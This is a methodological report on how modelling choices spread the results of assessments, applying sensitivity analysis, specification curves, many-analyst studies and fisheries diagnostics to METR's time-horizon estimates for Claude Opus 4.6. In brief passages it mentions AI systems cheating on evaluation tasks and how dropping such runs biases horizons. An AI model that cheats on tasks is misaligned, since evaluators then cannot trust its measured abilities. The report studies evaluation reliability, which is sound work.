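The grid also shows an interaction that changing one choice at a time would miss. On either set of tasks, the common slope gives the shortest horizon of the four curves without the noise correction and the longest with it. The correction shortens the horizon by 26% to 39% for the other three curves but by only 3% to 6% for this one, probably because the slope no longer depends on Opus 4.6's results alone. The common slope alone multiplies the starting horizon of 11 hours 56 minutes by 0.70, and the noise correction alone multiplies it by 0.64. Applying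 both factors would give 5 hours 21 minutes, but making both changes together actually gives 7 hours 51 minutes.

The results for all tasks and for private tasks belong in separate ranges, because the right task set depends on whether Opus 4.6 saw the public tasks in training. If it did not, all tasks can be used, and the horizon is between 6 hours 49 minutes and 11 hours 56 minutes. If it did, only the private tasks should be used, and the horizon is between 5 hours 9 minutes and 7 hours 27 minutes.

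### Dividing up the spread

Variance-based analysis puts a number on how much each choice matters. Let Y be the result and X one of the choices. The first-order index of X is the share of the variance that X causes alone:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

To calculate it, the analyst averages the results for each option of X, takes the variance of those averages, and divides by the variance of all the results. The total index adds every interaction that involves X:

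T = E[Var(Y | all other choices)] / Var(Y).

Here the analyst holds every other choice fixed, measures the variance that remains as X changes, averages this over all settings of the other choices, and divides as before.

METR did not publish these indices, so the figures below are this report's calculations from METR's table. They use the natural logarithm of each horizon in minutes, so that equal ratios count equally, and assume that every option is equally credible.

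1. The 16 logarithms have a mean of 6.080 (which corresponds to 7 hours 17 minutes) and a variance of 0.0687.
2. The mean is 6.269 for all tasks and 5.890 for private tasks. Each is 0.1897 from the overall mean, so the variance of the two means is 0.1897² = 0.0360. Dividing by 0.0687 gives a first-order index of 52% for the task set.
3. The mean is 6.233 without the noise correction and 5.926 with it. The variance of these means is 0.0235, so the index is 34%.
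4. The means for the four curves, in the order of the table, are 6.134, 6.082, 6.009 and 6.093. Their variance is only 0.0020, which gives an index of 3%.
5. For the total index of the curve, the variance within each column of the table is 0.0192, 0.0032, 0.0098 and 0.0010. The average is 0.0083, which is 12% of the total variance.

The same method gives the other total indices:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
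|---|---|---|
| Task set | 52% | 54% |
| Noise correction | 34% | 44% |
| Curve | 3% | 12% |

The first-order indices add up to about 90%. Interactions account for the remaining 10%, and about four-fifths of that comes from the interaction between the curve and the noise correction. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards the total index of every choice involved.

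A choice with a high first-order index is the one to settle first. Here, finding out whether Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks would on average remove about half of the variance. If a choice's total index is close to zero, the analyst can pick any option. A low first-order index does not justify this. The choice of curve has a first-order index of only 3% because the common slope lowers the horizon without the noise correction and raises it with the correction, so the effects nearly cancel in the average. With uncorrected times, the standard curve and the common slope still give horizons that differ by 30%.

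The indices also depend on which headline result is analysed. METR's table gives 80% horizons for the same 16 specifications, which range from 51 to 96 minutes. By the same calculation, the task set alone explains 58% of their variance, the curve 20% and the noise correction 8%, so the curve now matters more than the noise correction.

A variance does not depend on where a threshold lies. The task set causes half of the spread in the 50% horizons, but it could not change the verdict at a threshold of 5 hours, because every result is above that. Assessors who must give a verdict need to look at the individual results as well as the indices.

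### CovidSim and its 940 parameters

Some assessments depend on hundreds of numerical settings, so the results of every combination can't be listed in a table as sixteen can. CovidSim, a simulation of individual people and their contacts developed at Imperial College London, helped persuade the British government in March 2020 to try to suppress the coronavirus. Researchers counted 940 parameters in its input files and published a sensitivity analysis of them in 2021.

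The researchers could ignore many of the parameters, such as those for vaccination, because the covid simulations did not use them. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 to vary in exploratory runs, which reduced the list to 19. Some of the other 880 may matter, since the researchers left them out on expert judgement instead of testing them.

Even 19 parameters with three values each would make more than a billion combinations, so the researchers used an adaptive method. It starts with one value for every parameter, tries additional values, and keeps adding values for the parameters that change the predictions most. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. In the stricter scenario, schools closed and social distancing began when hospitals admitted 60 new intensive-care patients in a week. In the looser one, the threshold was 400 and the virus was slightly more infectious.

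| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the three main parameters alone | About 50% | About 67% |
| Sum of first-order indices for all 19 parameters | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Average spread of the parameters (standard deviation divided by mean) | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |

The three main parameters were how far social distancing reduced contacts, how soon people with symptoms began to isolate, and, early in the epidemic, how long it took an infected person to become infectious. The first two describe how people respond to the epidemic, which scientists could not have measured in advance.

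The simulation magnified the uncertainty in its parameters by a factor of three in the stricter scenario and two in the looser one. Imperial originally forecast 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost twice as high, and in a few unlikely cases the total was five or six times the original forecast. In the looser scenario, a run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other plausible settings reached that total in under 200 days.

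Despite this wide spread, the predictions did not match Britain's recorded deaths. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too late. (Imperial had not claimed that its settings would predict the death toll. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once.) The researchers had varied the parameters but kept the simulation's structure fixed, along with the policy triggers and the infectiousness of the virus within each scenario. The 16 horizons for Opus 4.6 are limited in the same way because they all rely on METR's tasks, scaffold and scoring rules. The true horizon could therefore lie outside their range even if one of the four curves is exactly right.

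Variance-based analysis is the best of the three methods when there are many numerical settings and the aim is to decide which ones deserve more research. But it requires a range of plausible values for every setting, and giving a setting a wider range makes it look more important.

### Testing a set of results as a whole

A grid of results may still not settle whether there is any effect at all. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a test for this. They first list every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid, and does not duplicate another (as taking the logarithm of x + 1.1 would duplicate taking that of x + 1). If there are too many to run, they draw a few thousand at random. They then plot the estimates in ascending order, with a grid of marks below showing the options used for each. In a plot of the 16 horizons for Opus 4.6, the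 marks would show that the five shortest all come from private tasks, and the four longest from the full set of tasks without the noise correction.

The last step is the joint test. Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated it on a much-disputed study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 1,704 (99%) were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

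To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which broke any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500 datasets, at least as many specifications were significant as in the real data (37). The joint p-value was therefore 425/500 = 0.85, meaning that the real data contained no more evidence of an effect than shuffled data usually does.

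The test can also confirm a result. In a field experiment on hiring, researchers sent employers fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. All 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for applicants with these names, and 85 were significant, which almost never happened in shuffled data (p < 0.002). The evidence was weaker for a second claim from the same experiment, that a better CV helped Black applicants less. Only 13 of the 90 specifications were significant, and the joint p-value was 0.16. The journal version of the paper, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), likewise describes one of the three findings as robust, one as weak and one as not robust at all.

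In AI safety, the test is best suited to uplift trials, in which researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and measure whether it helps them with a dangerous task. An analyst can shuffle the record of who had access, as with the hurricane names. A time horizon has no natural value for "no effect", so there is nothing to shuffle. The nearest equivalent is to run every specification on each bootstrap sample of tasks and count how many specifications give a time horizon above the threshold.

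### Near-duplicates and majorities

Counting the results on each side of a large grid can be misleading, because the specifications are not separate pieces of evidence. They all reuse the same data, and many differ only slightly. In the hurricane study, 99% of specifications agreed, but about 16% of the shuffled datasets produced agreement at least as strong. In the hiring experiment, all 90 specifications agreed, but the p-value for the direction of the results was 0.125. Since the test gives half weight to exact ties, this implies that about a quarter of the shuffled datasets were unanimous too. The convincing evidence of discrimination was the number of significant results.

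Near-duplicate options can also change the share of results above a threshold. Suppose an analyst of Opus 4.6 tried three versions of the noise correction, each extending the trend differently, instead of the one in METR's table. The grid would grow from 16 results to 32. If all the corrected horizons remained below 10 hours, the share of results above that threshold would fall from 19% to 9% with no new data. The rule against redundant specifications helps, but someone still has to decide how similar two options must be to count as duplicates. A joint test is less vulnerable because the same near-duplicates appear in every shuffled dataset.

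For the same reason, the share of specifications that support a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. Three of the 16 horizons are above 10 hours, but that does not mean there is a 19% chance that the true horizon is above 10 hours. To estimate that chance, an analyst would have to judge how credible each specification is and then add the sampling error. Steegen et al. say that a multiverse analysis gives no single value for the strength of the evidence and sets no threshold for calling a result robust.

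Results can also agree in direction but differ in size. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the AI systems tested in academic papers were behind the best one available at the time. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, but most of the testing dates were estimated. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was 3.52 points. Both figures show that academic tests lag behind, but one is about three times the other. Papers that report their dates may also be more careful in other ways, so the difference may not come only from estimating the dates.

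### Who draws up the list

The spread of a grid depends on the person who chose the options, and so do the variance shares. If an analyst left the common-slope curve out of the Opus 4.6 grid, the task set would explain 48% of the variance and the noise correction 49%, so the two would change places. The weights matter as well. METR suspects that Opus 4.6's scores on the public research problems are genuine. A reader who agreed, and gave the private-task results only a one-in-ten chance of being the right ones, would attribute 23% of the variance to the task set and 57% to the noise correction. (These are again the author's own calculations.)

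Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent experts will list different sets of reasonable choices, and think it neither possible nor desirable to remove that judgement. They argue that the method separates two kinds of disagreement. If two analysts have similar lists but had published opposite results, the conflict came from arbitrary choices, and running both lists will resolve it. If their lists barely overlap, they disagree about theory, and more data analysis won't help. Steegen et al. also concede that the list is subjective, but consider it much more misleading to report one arbitrary combination. Both replies are persuasive arguments against reporting a single result, but neither gives a reason to assume that the truth lies within the range of results the listed choices produce.

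An analyst could still add or leave out options to get a convenient range. Some psychologists now ask many other researchers to propose the options, which makes this harder. Another approach is to skip the grid and have many analysts each work on the data as they think best.

### Giving many analysts the same data

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football players and asked whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

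A single dataset might be unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a much broader test, in which 457 analysts carried out 504 re-analyses of 100 published studies. At least five analysts worked independently on each study. Each received the original data and one claim to examine, and reported a single main result.

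| Outcome of the re-analyses | Share |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original study | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 2% |
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect size within 0.20 standard deviations of the original | 57% |

(The last two rows cover the 396 re-analyses for which Aczel and colleagues could compare effect sizes.)

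Conclusions were thus considerably more stable than estimates. But all the analysts agreed with the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. If each re-analysis independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed in about 22 studies. The disagreements must therefore cluster in certain studies, so an average rate of robustness is a poor guide to any particular study.

Aczel and colleagues found no sign that agreement with the original results rose with analysts' self-rated expertise or with sample size. The type of study seemed to matter more. Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every re-analysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. This is a reason for caution about time horizons, because estimating them involves many of the decisions that make observational studies fragile, such as what to include and how to weight it.

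The new effects also tended to be smaller than the originals, averaging 0.49 standard deviations against 0.73. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the re-analysts may have favoured ones that gave small effects. The project probably understates the disagreement in some respects. The re-analysts could see the original paper, which may have influenced their choices, and Aczel and colleagues had excluded studies whose published results they could not reproduce. Five re-analysts per study are also too few to show the full range of reasonable results.

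Many-analyst studies show which choices experts make in practice, and they avoid the huge number of combinations in a full grid. But they are slow to organise, and because analysts differ in many choices at once, it is hard to tell which choice caused a difference in results. Running a grid afterwards over the options the analysts chose can help identify it.

Something similar has happened on a small scale because METR released its data. Nguyen and Fithian, Moss, Gulyas and ErnestScribbler have all re-analysed its test results. However, they knew METR's method and published horizons before they started, and they were not all trying to answer the same question. A stricter test would give several teams the runs, the task descriptions and one question, such as whether an AI system's 50% horizon is above 10 hours. It would withhold METR's answer until the teams had finished.

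## Checking the candidates and combining those that survive

A grid shows how far the results spread, but some of its specifications may fit the data badly or give a different answer whenever new data arrive. Fisheries scientists test specifications for these faults before deciding which to keep. *A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* (Carvalho, Winker and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual tests and applies them to shortfin mako sharks in the North Atlantic and Pacific hake off the west coast of North America.

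### Convergence and residuals

An analyst first checks that the fitting program has found the best fit by restarting it from random values and looking for a better one. In the hake assessment, 196 of 200 restarts returned to the original fit. In the mako assessment, 131 of 200 restarts reached no solution. None of the other 69 beat the original fit, but that is weaker evidence than if all 200 had reached a solution.

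The next check is whether the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values, scatter randomly around zero, as they should if the specification is adequate. A runs test counts the unbroken stretches of positive or negative residuals. Suppose five positive yearly residuals are followed by five negative ones. Only 2 of the 252 possible orderings of these signs have so few stretches, so chance would produce so few less than 1% of the time. Such a pattern often means that something the specification treats as constant, such as the sizes of fish that a fleet catches, has changed.

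In the mako assessment, one of 11 data series failed the runs test, with a p-value of 0.04. Sharks from one fishery were longer than the fitted values for several years in a row. If 11 independent series were all random, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one would fail at the 5% level, so a single failure is only a reason to look closer.

A flexible specification can fit almost anything, so good residuals don't show that a specification is right. When Carvalho and colleagues removed the age data from the hake assessment and let the number of young fish vary freely, the typical error in fitting the survey fell from 34% to 0.3%, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

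### Removing the latest years

Managers act on the estimate for the most recent year, which usually has the least data behind it. Retrospective analysis tests how well such estimates hold up. The analyst removes the last year of data, refits the statistical model, and compares the new final-year estimate with the full assessment's estimate for the same year. After repeating this for several years, the analyst averages the relative differences. The result is Mohn's rho:

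ρ = (1/n) × Σ (Xₜ − X̂ₜ) / X̂ₜ.

Here n is the number of years removed, Xₜ is the estimate for year t when the data stop at t, and X̂ₜ is the estimate for year t from the full data. In this invented example, the full data run to 2025:

| Data stop in | Estimate for that year (tonnes) | Estimate from the full data (tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 110,000 | 100,000 | +10% |
| 2023 | 118,000 | 100,000 | +18% |
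| 2022 | 132,000 | 110,000 | +20% |
| 2021 | 150,000 | 120,000 | +25% |
| 2020 | 140,000 | 125,000 | +12% |

The average is 17%, so ρ = 0.17. Under a common rule of thumb, values between −0.15 and 0.20 are acceptable for the spawning stock of long-lived species, and values between −0.22 and 0.30 for short-lived ones. This stock would pass if it were long-lived, even though managers would have overestimated it five years in a row.

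A large rho shows that the specification is becoming less consistent with the data, for example because natural mortality has risen or fleets have stopped reporting part of their catch. It doesn't identify the cause. Large errors can cancel and give a small rho, since differences of +40%, −35%, +30%, −30% and 0% average 1%. Carvalho and colleagues therefore also check that each shortened run stays within the full assessment's confidence interval. Their rho values were 0.06 for mako and −0.04 for hake, and both assessments passed the second check too.

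A specification can be perfectly consistent and still be inaccurate. Rho is zero for a specification that always estimates the stock at twice its true size, and for one that returns the same number every year regardless of the data.

### Forecasting years that have already happened

Hindcasting is a form of cross-validation that keeps the data in time order. The analyst again removes the latest years, but now uses the shortened assessment to predict the next observation, such as a survey result, and compares the prediction with the recorded value. A common score is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average forecast error by the average error from assuming that each value will equal the previous one.

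Suppose a survey index goes from 100 to 120, then 110, then 130. The simple rule is wrong by 20, 10 and 20. If the assessment forecasts 112, 118 and 121, it is wrong by 8, 8 and 9. The score is 25/50 = 0.5, so the assessment's total error is half that of the simple rule. A score above 1 means that the assessment's forecasts are worse than the simple rule's.

The hake assessment predicted the average age of fish well, with scores of 0.36 for the survey and 0.63 for the fishery. It scored just above 1 for the survey's index of abundance, though on only four forecasts. The score also depends on how much the data vary, because the simple rule is hard to beat when an index barely changes.

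Hindcasting can test only quantities that someone observes, and nobody observes the total fish stock. If one specification estimates 50,000 tonnes of fish and another estimates 100,000, but the first assumes that the survey catches twice as large a share of the stock, both can forecast the same survey catch.

### Testing the checks on invented fish

Scientists can measure how well a check works by creating data for an invented population whose true size they know. In *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*, Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues (2025) made 96 such populations and fitted 16 specifications to each, for 1,536 fits in all. One specification was correct. The others had wrong values for one or more of steepness, natural mortality, maximum length, and the size at which fish become catchable. Most of the wrong values were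 far enough off to change the estimated state of the stock by about 10%.

Most of the wrong specifications passed the checks. The runs test passed 97% of the correct specifications and 90% to 96% of the wrong ones. Only 5% of all fits had a rho outside the usual limits. The hindcast rejected 46% of the specifications with all four errors, but also 34% of the correct ones.

At these rates, passing either test is only weak evidence that a specification is correct. If, before testing, a specification is equally likely to be correct or to have all four errors, passing the hindcast raises the chance that it is correct from 50% to 55%, and passing the runs test raises it from 50% to about 52%.

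Kapur and colleagues report that nearly all specifications that failed several checks were wrong. However, about 92% of the fits that converged were wrong by design, so a random selection would also have been mostly wrong. The checks worked best when fishing had been heavy and the number of young fish steady, because the data then showed clear rises and falls that a wrong specification could fail to reproduce. Kapur and colleagues recommend using more than one check, and advise caution about using any single check to choose a best specification or set weights.

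### How past assessments have held up

*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) is in effect a retrospective analysis of real advice. It compares 756 final-year estimates from older assessments of 230 stocks with the latest assessments' estimates for the same years, measuring each stock as a share of its historical maximum.

By this standard, the older estimates were 11.5% too high on average, with 152 stocks overestimated and 77 underestimated. About 17% of the older assessments gave more than 1.5 times the latest value, and 8.5% gave more than twice the latest value. Successive assessments' estimates of biomass in the same year differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska the factor was 1.49, far outside the uncertainty intervals of the individual assessments.

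The errors were worst for overfished stocks. Older assessments often showed these stocks starting to recover in the last two years assessed, but later assessments no longer showed the recovery. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries". After adjusting for the bias, they estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed to below a tenth of their maximum, compared with 13 in the latest assessments. In their commentary *Taking stock of global fisheries*, Froese and Pauly (2024) accept the finding and conclude that current assessments overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover.

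Some of the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks could come from how Edgar and colleagues sorted them. Suppose every stock is really at 40% of its maximum, and each assessment puts it at 30% or 50% at random. For stocks that the latest assessment puts at 30%, the older estimates average 40%, so they look a third too high although no assessment is biased. For stocks put at 50%, the older estimates look too low. Edgar and colleagues found this pattern of opposite errors. They got similar results when they classified stocks by their state five years earlier, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because errors in an assessment carry over from year to year. The sorting doesn't affect the 11.5% average, which covers all the stocks.

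The latest assessment is also only an estimate, so the comparison measures how much estimates were revised, not how far they were from the truth. The study didn't compare assessments that had passed the standard checks with ones that had failed. Even so, these stocks were unusually well documented, and the bias was no smaller in recent assessments than in older ones, which is good evidence that current practice, including the checks, fails to catch large errors.

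### Base case, grid or ensemble

When several specifications survive, assessors can choose one as a base case and report the others as sensitivity runs, show all the results as a grid, or weight each specification and combine the results. *Addressing uncertainty in WCPFC stock assessments* (Neubauer, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how scientists advising the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission make this choice. Working groups for the northern Pacific preferred a single base case, while the Pacific Community had used large grids, often treating every specification as equally plausible. The two approaches had recently become more similar, but the Commission had no explicit rules for building or weighting an ensemble, and the review found no agreed best practice.

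A base case is the easiest to explain and check. But its sensitivity runs seldom affect the advice, so a reader may see that another defensible specification reverses the verdict and still get a recommendation that relies on the base case.

A grid avoids singling out one specification, but it can include combinations that make no biological sense. Suppose fast-growing fish usually have high natural mortality and slow-growing fish have low. A grid that crosses two growth rates with two mortality rates, weighting all four pairs equally, gives half its weight to the mismatched pairs. If only one of those pairs puts the stock below its reference point, the grid shows a 25% risk. If the mismatched pairs should each get 10% of the weight, the risk is 10%. Neubauer and colleagues therefore recommend judging the plausibility of such constants jointly and giving a reason for every value.

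They also recommend including the sampling error of each specification. If two specifications put a stock at 1.1 and 1.2 times its reference point, the estimates alone show no risk that the stock is below it. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the average risk is about 23%. For weighting, they prefer analysts to say beforehand which outcomes would be implausible. If an unexpected result means that specifications have to be weighted later, the analysts should propose the weights themselves.

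Scott, Jardim and colleagues (2016), in *An Applied Framework for Incorporating Multiple Sources of Uncertainty*, built an ensemble for hake off Spain and Portugal. They paired each of 18 assessment set-ups with each of two assumptions about natural mortality, and fitted each of the resulting 36 specifications to 1,000 versions of the data with different growth constants. In ten specifications, the estimates of fishing pressure in the final year fell into two clusters. Scott and colleagues treated this as a sign of an unstable fit, rejected those ten, and took a simple average of the other 26.

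Both steps could have removed real uncertainty. If the growth constants determined which cluster an estimate fell into, the two clusters represented different answers to an open question about growth. For one of the surviving specifications, the program found a solution for only 612 of the 1,000 versions. If it fails mainly for certain growth constants, ignoring the failures biases the result, much as dropping runs that involved cheating can bias a time horizon.

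### Two answers for bigeye tuna

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific. In 2018 its scientists decided their assessment of bigeye tuna was too unreliable to support advice, because new data changed the results too much. The assessment also implied that the number of young bigeye had doubled in the mid-1990s, just as the catch from purse-seine nets rose from 10,000 to nearly 50,000 tonnes in three years. Outside reviewers thought the doubling was probably an artefact of the statistical model.

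In *Risk analysis for management of the tropical tuna fishery*, Aires-da-Silva, Maunder and colleagues (2020) replaced the single assessment with 12 set-ups based on different explanations for the doubling. They ran each with four values of steepness. Four of the 48 specifications did not converge, leaving 44. In the table, fishing pressure and spawning stock are relative to the levels that give the maximum sustainable yield.

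| Explanation for the doubling | Set-ups | Weight | Fishing pressure | Spawning stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fault before 2000, so use only later data | 4 | 44% | 1.36–1.84 | 0.32–0.59 |
| Wrong growth curve | 1 | 24% | 0.59 | 1.85 |
| The doubling was real | 4 | 21% | 0.82–1.82 | 0.34–1.32 |
| Longlines miss the largest fish | 1 | 9% | 0.73 | 1.53 |
| Wrong natural mortality for adults | 1 | 2% | 0.89 | 1.16 |
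| Fish move in or out of the area | 1 | 1% | 0.81 | 1.31 |

(The weights add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The weights came from expert opinion, the plausibility of the estimates, diagnostic checks, and how well each specification fit the data, though fit played only a limited part, according to IATTC's *Implementing risk analysis* (2020). To combine the specifications, the scientists multiplied each one's probability of crossing a reference point by its weight and added the results. They found a 50% probability that fishing pressure was too high and a 53% probability that the spawning stock was too small.

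Those figures suggest a stock close to its reference points, but hardly any of the specifications describe one. Six set-ups put fishing pressure above the reference level and six put it below. The published figures for each set-up give these averages for the two groups:

| | Pessimistic group | Optimistic group | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 47% | 53% | 100% |
| Fishing pressure | 1.47 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
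| Spawning stock | 0.53 | 1.56 | 1.09 |
| Probability that fishing pressure is too high | 96% | 11% | 50% |
| Probability that the spawning stock is too small | Almost 100% | 13% | 53% |

Only two of the 12 set-ups, which together carry 7% of the weight, estimate the spawning stock to be within 0.2 of the combined mean of 1.09. The choice of average also changes the conclusion, because the mean is just above the reference point while the median of the combined distribution, 0.92, is below it.

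The combined probability of 50% depends mostly on how the scientists divided the weight between the two groups of models. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one group to the other changes it by about 8.5 points. Changing the seasonal closure for purse-seine boats has less effect. The optimistic group gives a 31% chance that fishing pressure is too high even with no closure, and the pessimistic group gives 88% even with a 100-day closure.

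In IATTC's *Bigeye tuna benchmark assessment 2019*, the results depended mainly on whether a set-up used the full record or only data from 2000 onwards, and less on steepness. All the set-ups with only recent data found too few spawners at every value of steepness, while the one that estimated growth from the full record and the one in which longlines miss large fish found enough at every value. None of the available data or checks could show which group was right.

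Averaging also mattered for a rule in force at the time, which required IATTC to act if the probability that fishing pressure exceeded a higher, more dangerous limit was above 10%. The combined probability was 5%, but this was the average of almost zero in the optimistic group and about 10%, right at the trigger, in the pessimistic one. The staff advised that the existing 72-day closure was adequate in the short term, and IATTC records that they also recommended precautions to stop fishing pressure from rising.

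Aires-da-Silva and colleagues warned against relying on averages or simple probability statements and recommended looking at the whole distribution. A year later, a statement by the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, carried by Saving Seafood (2021), left out this warning and summarised the assessment as a 53% probability that bigeye was overfished and a 50% probability of overfishing.

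A combined figure can still be useful when the specifications' results form a single cluster. In the same year, all 48 specifications for yellowfin tuna converged and their results formed one peak, giving a 9% probability that fishing pressure was too high. An analyst should therefore plot the results before averaging them.

### The same checks on time horizons

Residual checks also apply directly to time horizons. The analyst sorts the tasks by length and looks for long stretches in which an AI system does better, or worse, than the fitted curve predicts. This can reveal patterns like the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

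Retrospective analysis needs more adaptation. METR fits each AI system separately, so removing the newest system changes the trend but not the other systems' horizons. Horizons do change when METR revises its tasks. In January 2026, it moved to version 1.1 of its suite, removing 15 tasks, adding 73 and revising 53, which left 102 of the new suite's 228 tasks unchanged.

METR published horizons on both suites for seven AI systems. Applying the formula for Mohn's rho, with the old suite as the earlier estimate, gives 0.14, which would pass the rule of thumb for long-lived fish. But relative to the new suite, the old suite's estimates were 54% and 136% too high for two versions of GPT-4 and too low for the five newer systems. For those five alone, rho is −0.18, which would fail. The opposite errors cancel in the average, but they made progress look slower.

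The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but METR points out that the interval allows for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran some systems with both programs to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon on the old tasks was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The new tasks lengthened the horizon by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect, although random variation between runs could explain part of that gap.

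Indirect estimates of horizons can be even less stable. In February 2026 a forecaster used scores on ten other benchmarks to predict the horizons that METR would find for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The first fit put Opus 4.6 well ahead, largely because of one reasoning test. The forecaster then added scores for Google's newly released Gemini 3.1 Pro. This lowered the estimated difficulty of the reasoning test and raised that of a coding test, which put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead. Refitting without each of the latest systems in turn would have exposed this weakness before anyone relied on the ranking.

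Hindcasting can also test the trend, but the usual baseline, which assumes no progress, is too easy to beat. In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, that rate gives about 3 hours 17 minutes a year later, when Opus 4.6 came out with a measured horizon of 12 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, but the baseline was too low by a factor of 12. The forecast therefore passes comfortably, with a scaled error of about 0.5 (its error in doublings divided by the baseline's). A better baseline for AI systems would be a continuation of the previous trend.

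### What a simulated AI evaluation would need

A simulation test of a time horizon would start with invented AI systems whose true success rates the analyst has set. The analyst would then

1. create task families in which some tasks are harder than others of the same length,
2. add errors to the human times, as large as those METR measured,
3. generate several correlated runs per task, including some cheating and some scoring mistakes,
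4. put the results through the whole analysis, including the weights, the curve and the bootstrap, and
5. repeat this hundreds of times, recording how far the estimated horizons are from the true ones and how often the 95% intervals contain the truth.

The true success rates should not always follow the curve the analyst fits, or the test will be too easy. For example, suppose an AI system fails 2% of tasks through carelessness, whatever their length, and otherwise follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 12 hours. Its true 50% horizon is about 11.5 hours. If the suite contains only 5-minute and 4-hour tasks and there is no random noise, the system passes 97.3% of the 5-minute tasks and 73.5% of the 4-hour tasks. A standard logistic curve fits both rates exactly, so the residuals are zero, but it gives a horizon of 18.6 hours, which is 61% too long.

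On 12-hour tasks, the fitted curve predicts 57% success, but the true rate is 49%. Detecting that gap at two standard errors would take about 150 independent tasks of that length.

A simulation of this kind needs no new runs of real AI systems, so the main thing it requires is the analyst's time. It would also show which checks are worth using, as Kapur and colleagues' study did for fish. Cheating is the hardest part to invent realistically, because the result depends on whether a system that cheats could have done the task honestly. An analyst who doesn't know should simulate both cases and prefer a specification that gives acceptable errors in each. The simulation can't show whether the tasks in the suite resemble the dangerous work the assessment is meant to address, because the analyst has to assume the link between them when inventing the data.

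## From a range of results to a decision

A range of results matters to a decision only if defensible specifications give results on both sides of the decision threshold. METR's 16 time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 run from about 5 to 12 hours. All of them would trigger a rule that requires safeguards above 4 hours, but with a 10-hour threshold the decision would depend on which specification was used.

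### The crossing test

An analyst can test for this in three steps:

1. Locate the line. Write down the value at which the decision changes, in the same units as the result.
2. Find the smallest change that crosses it. For a numerical setting, solve for the break-even value. For choices between discrete options, count how many have to change at once.
3. Judge whether that change is plausible, using evidence about the choice itself and not its effect on the result.

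Take the correction for noise in the human task times. The published horizon for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's full correction cuts it by 36%. If the horizon falls exponentially as noise is removed, as METR assumed, then removing a share s of the noise variance gives a horizon of

11.98 × 0.64^s hours.

This equals 10 hours when s is 0.40, so correcting for 40% of the estimated noise is enough to cross a 10-hour line. People's times on the same task vary so much that it would be hard to argue that less than 40% of this noise is real. However, METR could not rule out that noise had no effect on this system's horizon, so it is still unclear which side of the 10-hour line the horizon falls on.

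At 5 hours, s would have to be 1.96 for the verdict to change, which means removing almost twice as much noise as there is. It could still change if METR has underestimated the effect of noise, but the full correction would have to be 58%, close to the largest METR considered possible.

If a plausible change in a modelling choice moves the result across the decision threshold, the best response is to collect evidence that settles which choice is right. When the decision can't wait for that evidence, the decision-maker needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, and fisheries managers have developed two.

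### A margin that grows with uncertainty

American fisheries managers must set catch limits whether or not the scientists agree. Many use the P* ("P-star") approach, in which P* is the highest acceptable probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true overfishing limit. Suppose the scientists' best estimate of that limit is L, and the logarithm of the true limit is normally distributed around log L with standard deviation σ. The probability that a catch C is too high is then Φ((log C − log L)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to P* and solving for C gives

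C = L × e^(σ × Φ⁻¹(P*)).

For P* = 0.40, Φ⁻¹(P*) is −0.253. With σ = 0.36 and an estimated limit of 10,000 tonnes, the permitted catch is 10,000 × e^(−0.091), or 9,128 tonnes. The table gives the catch for other values.

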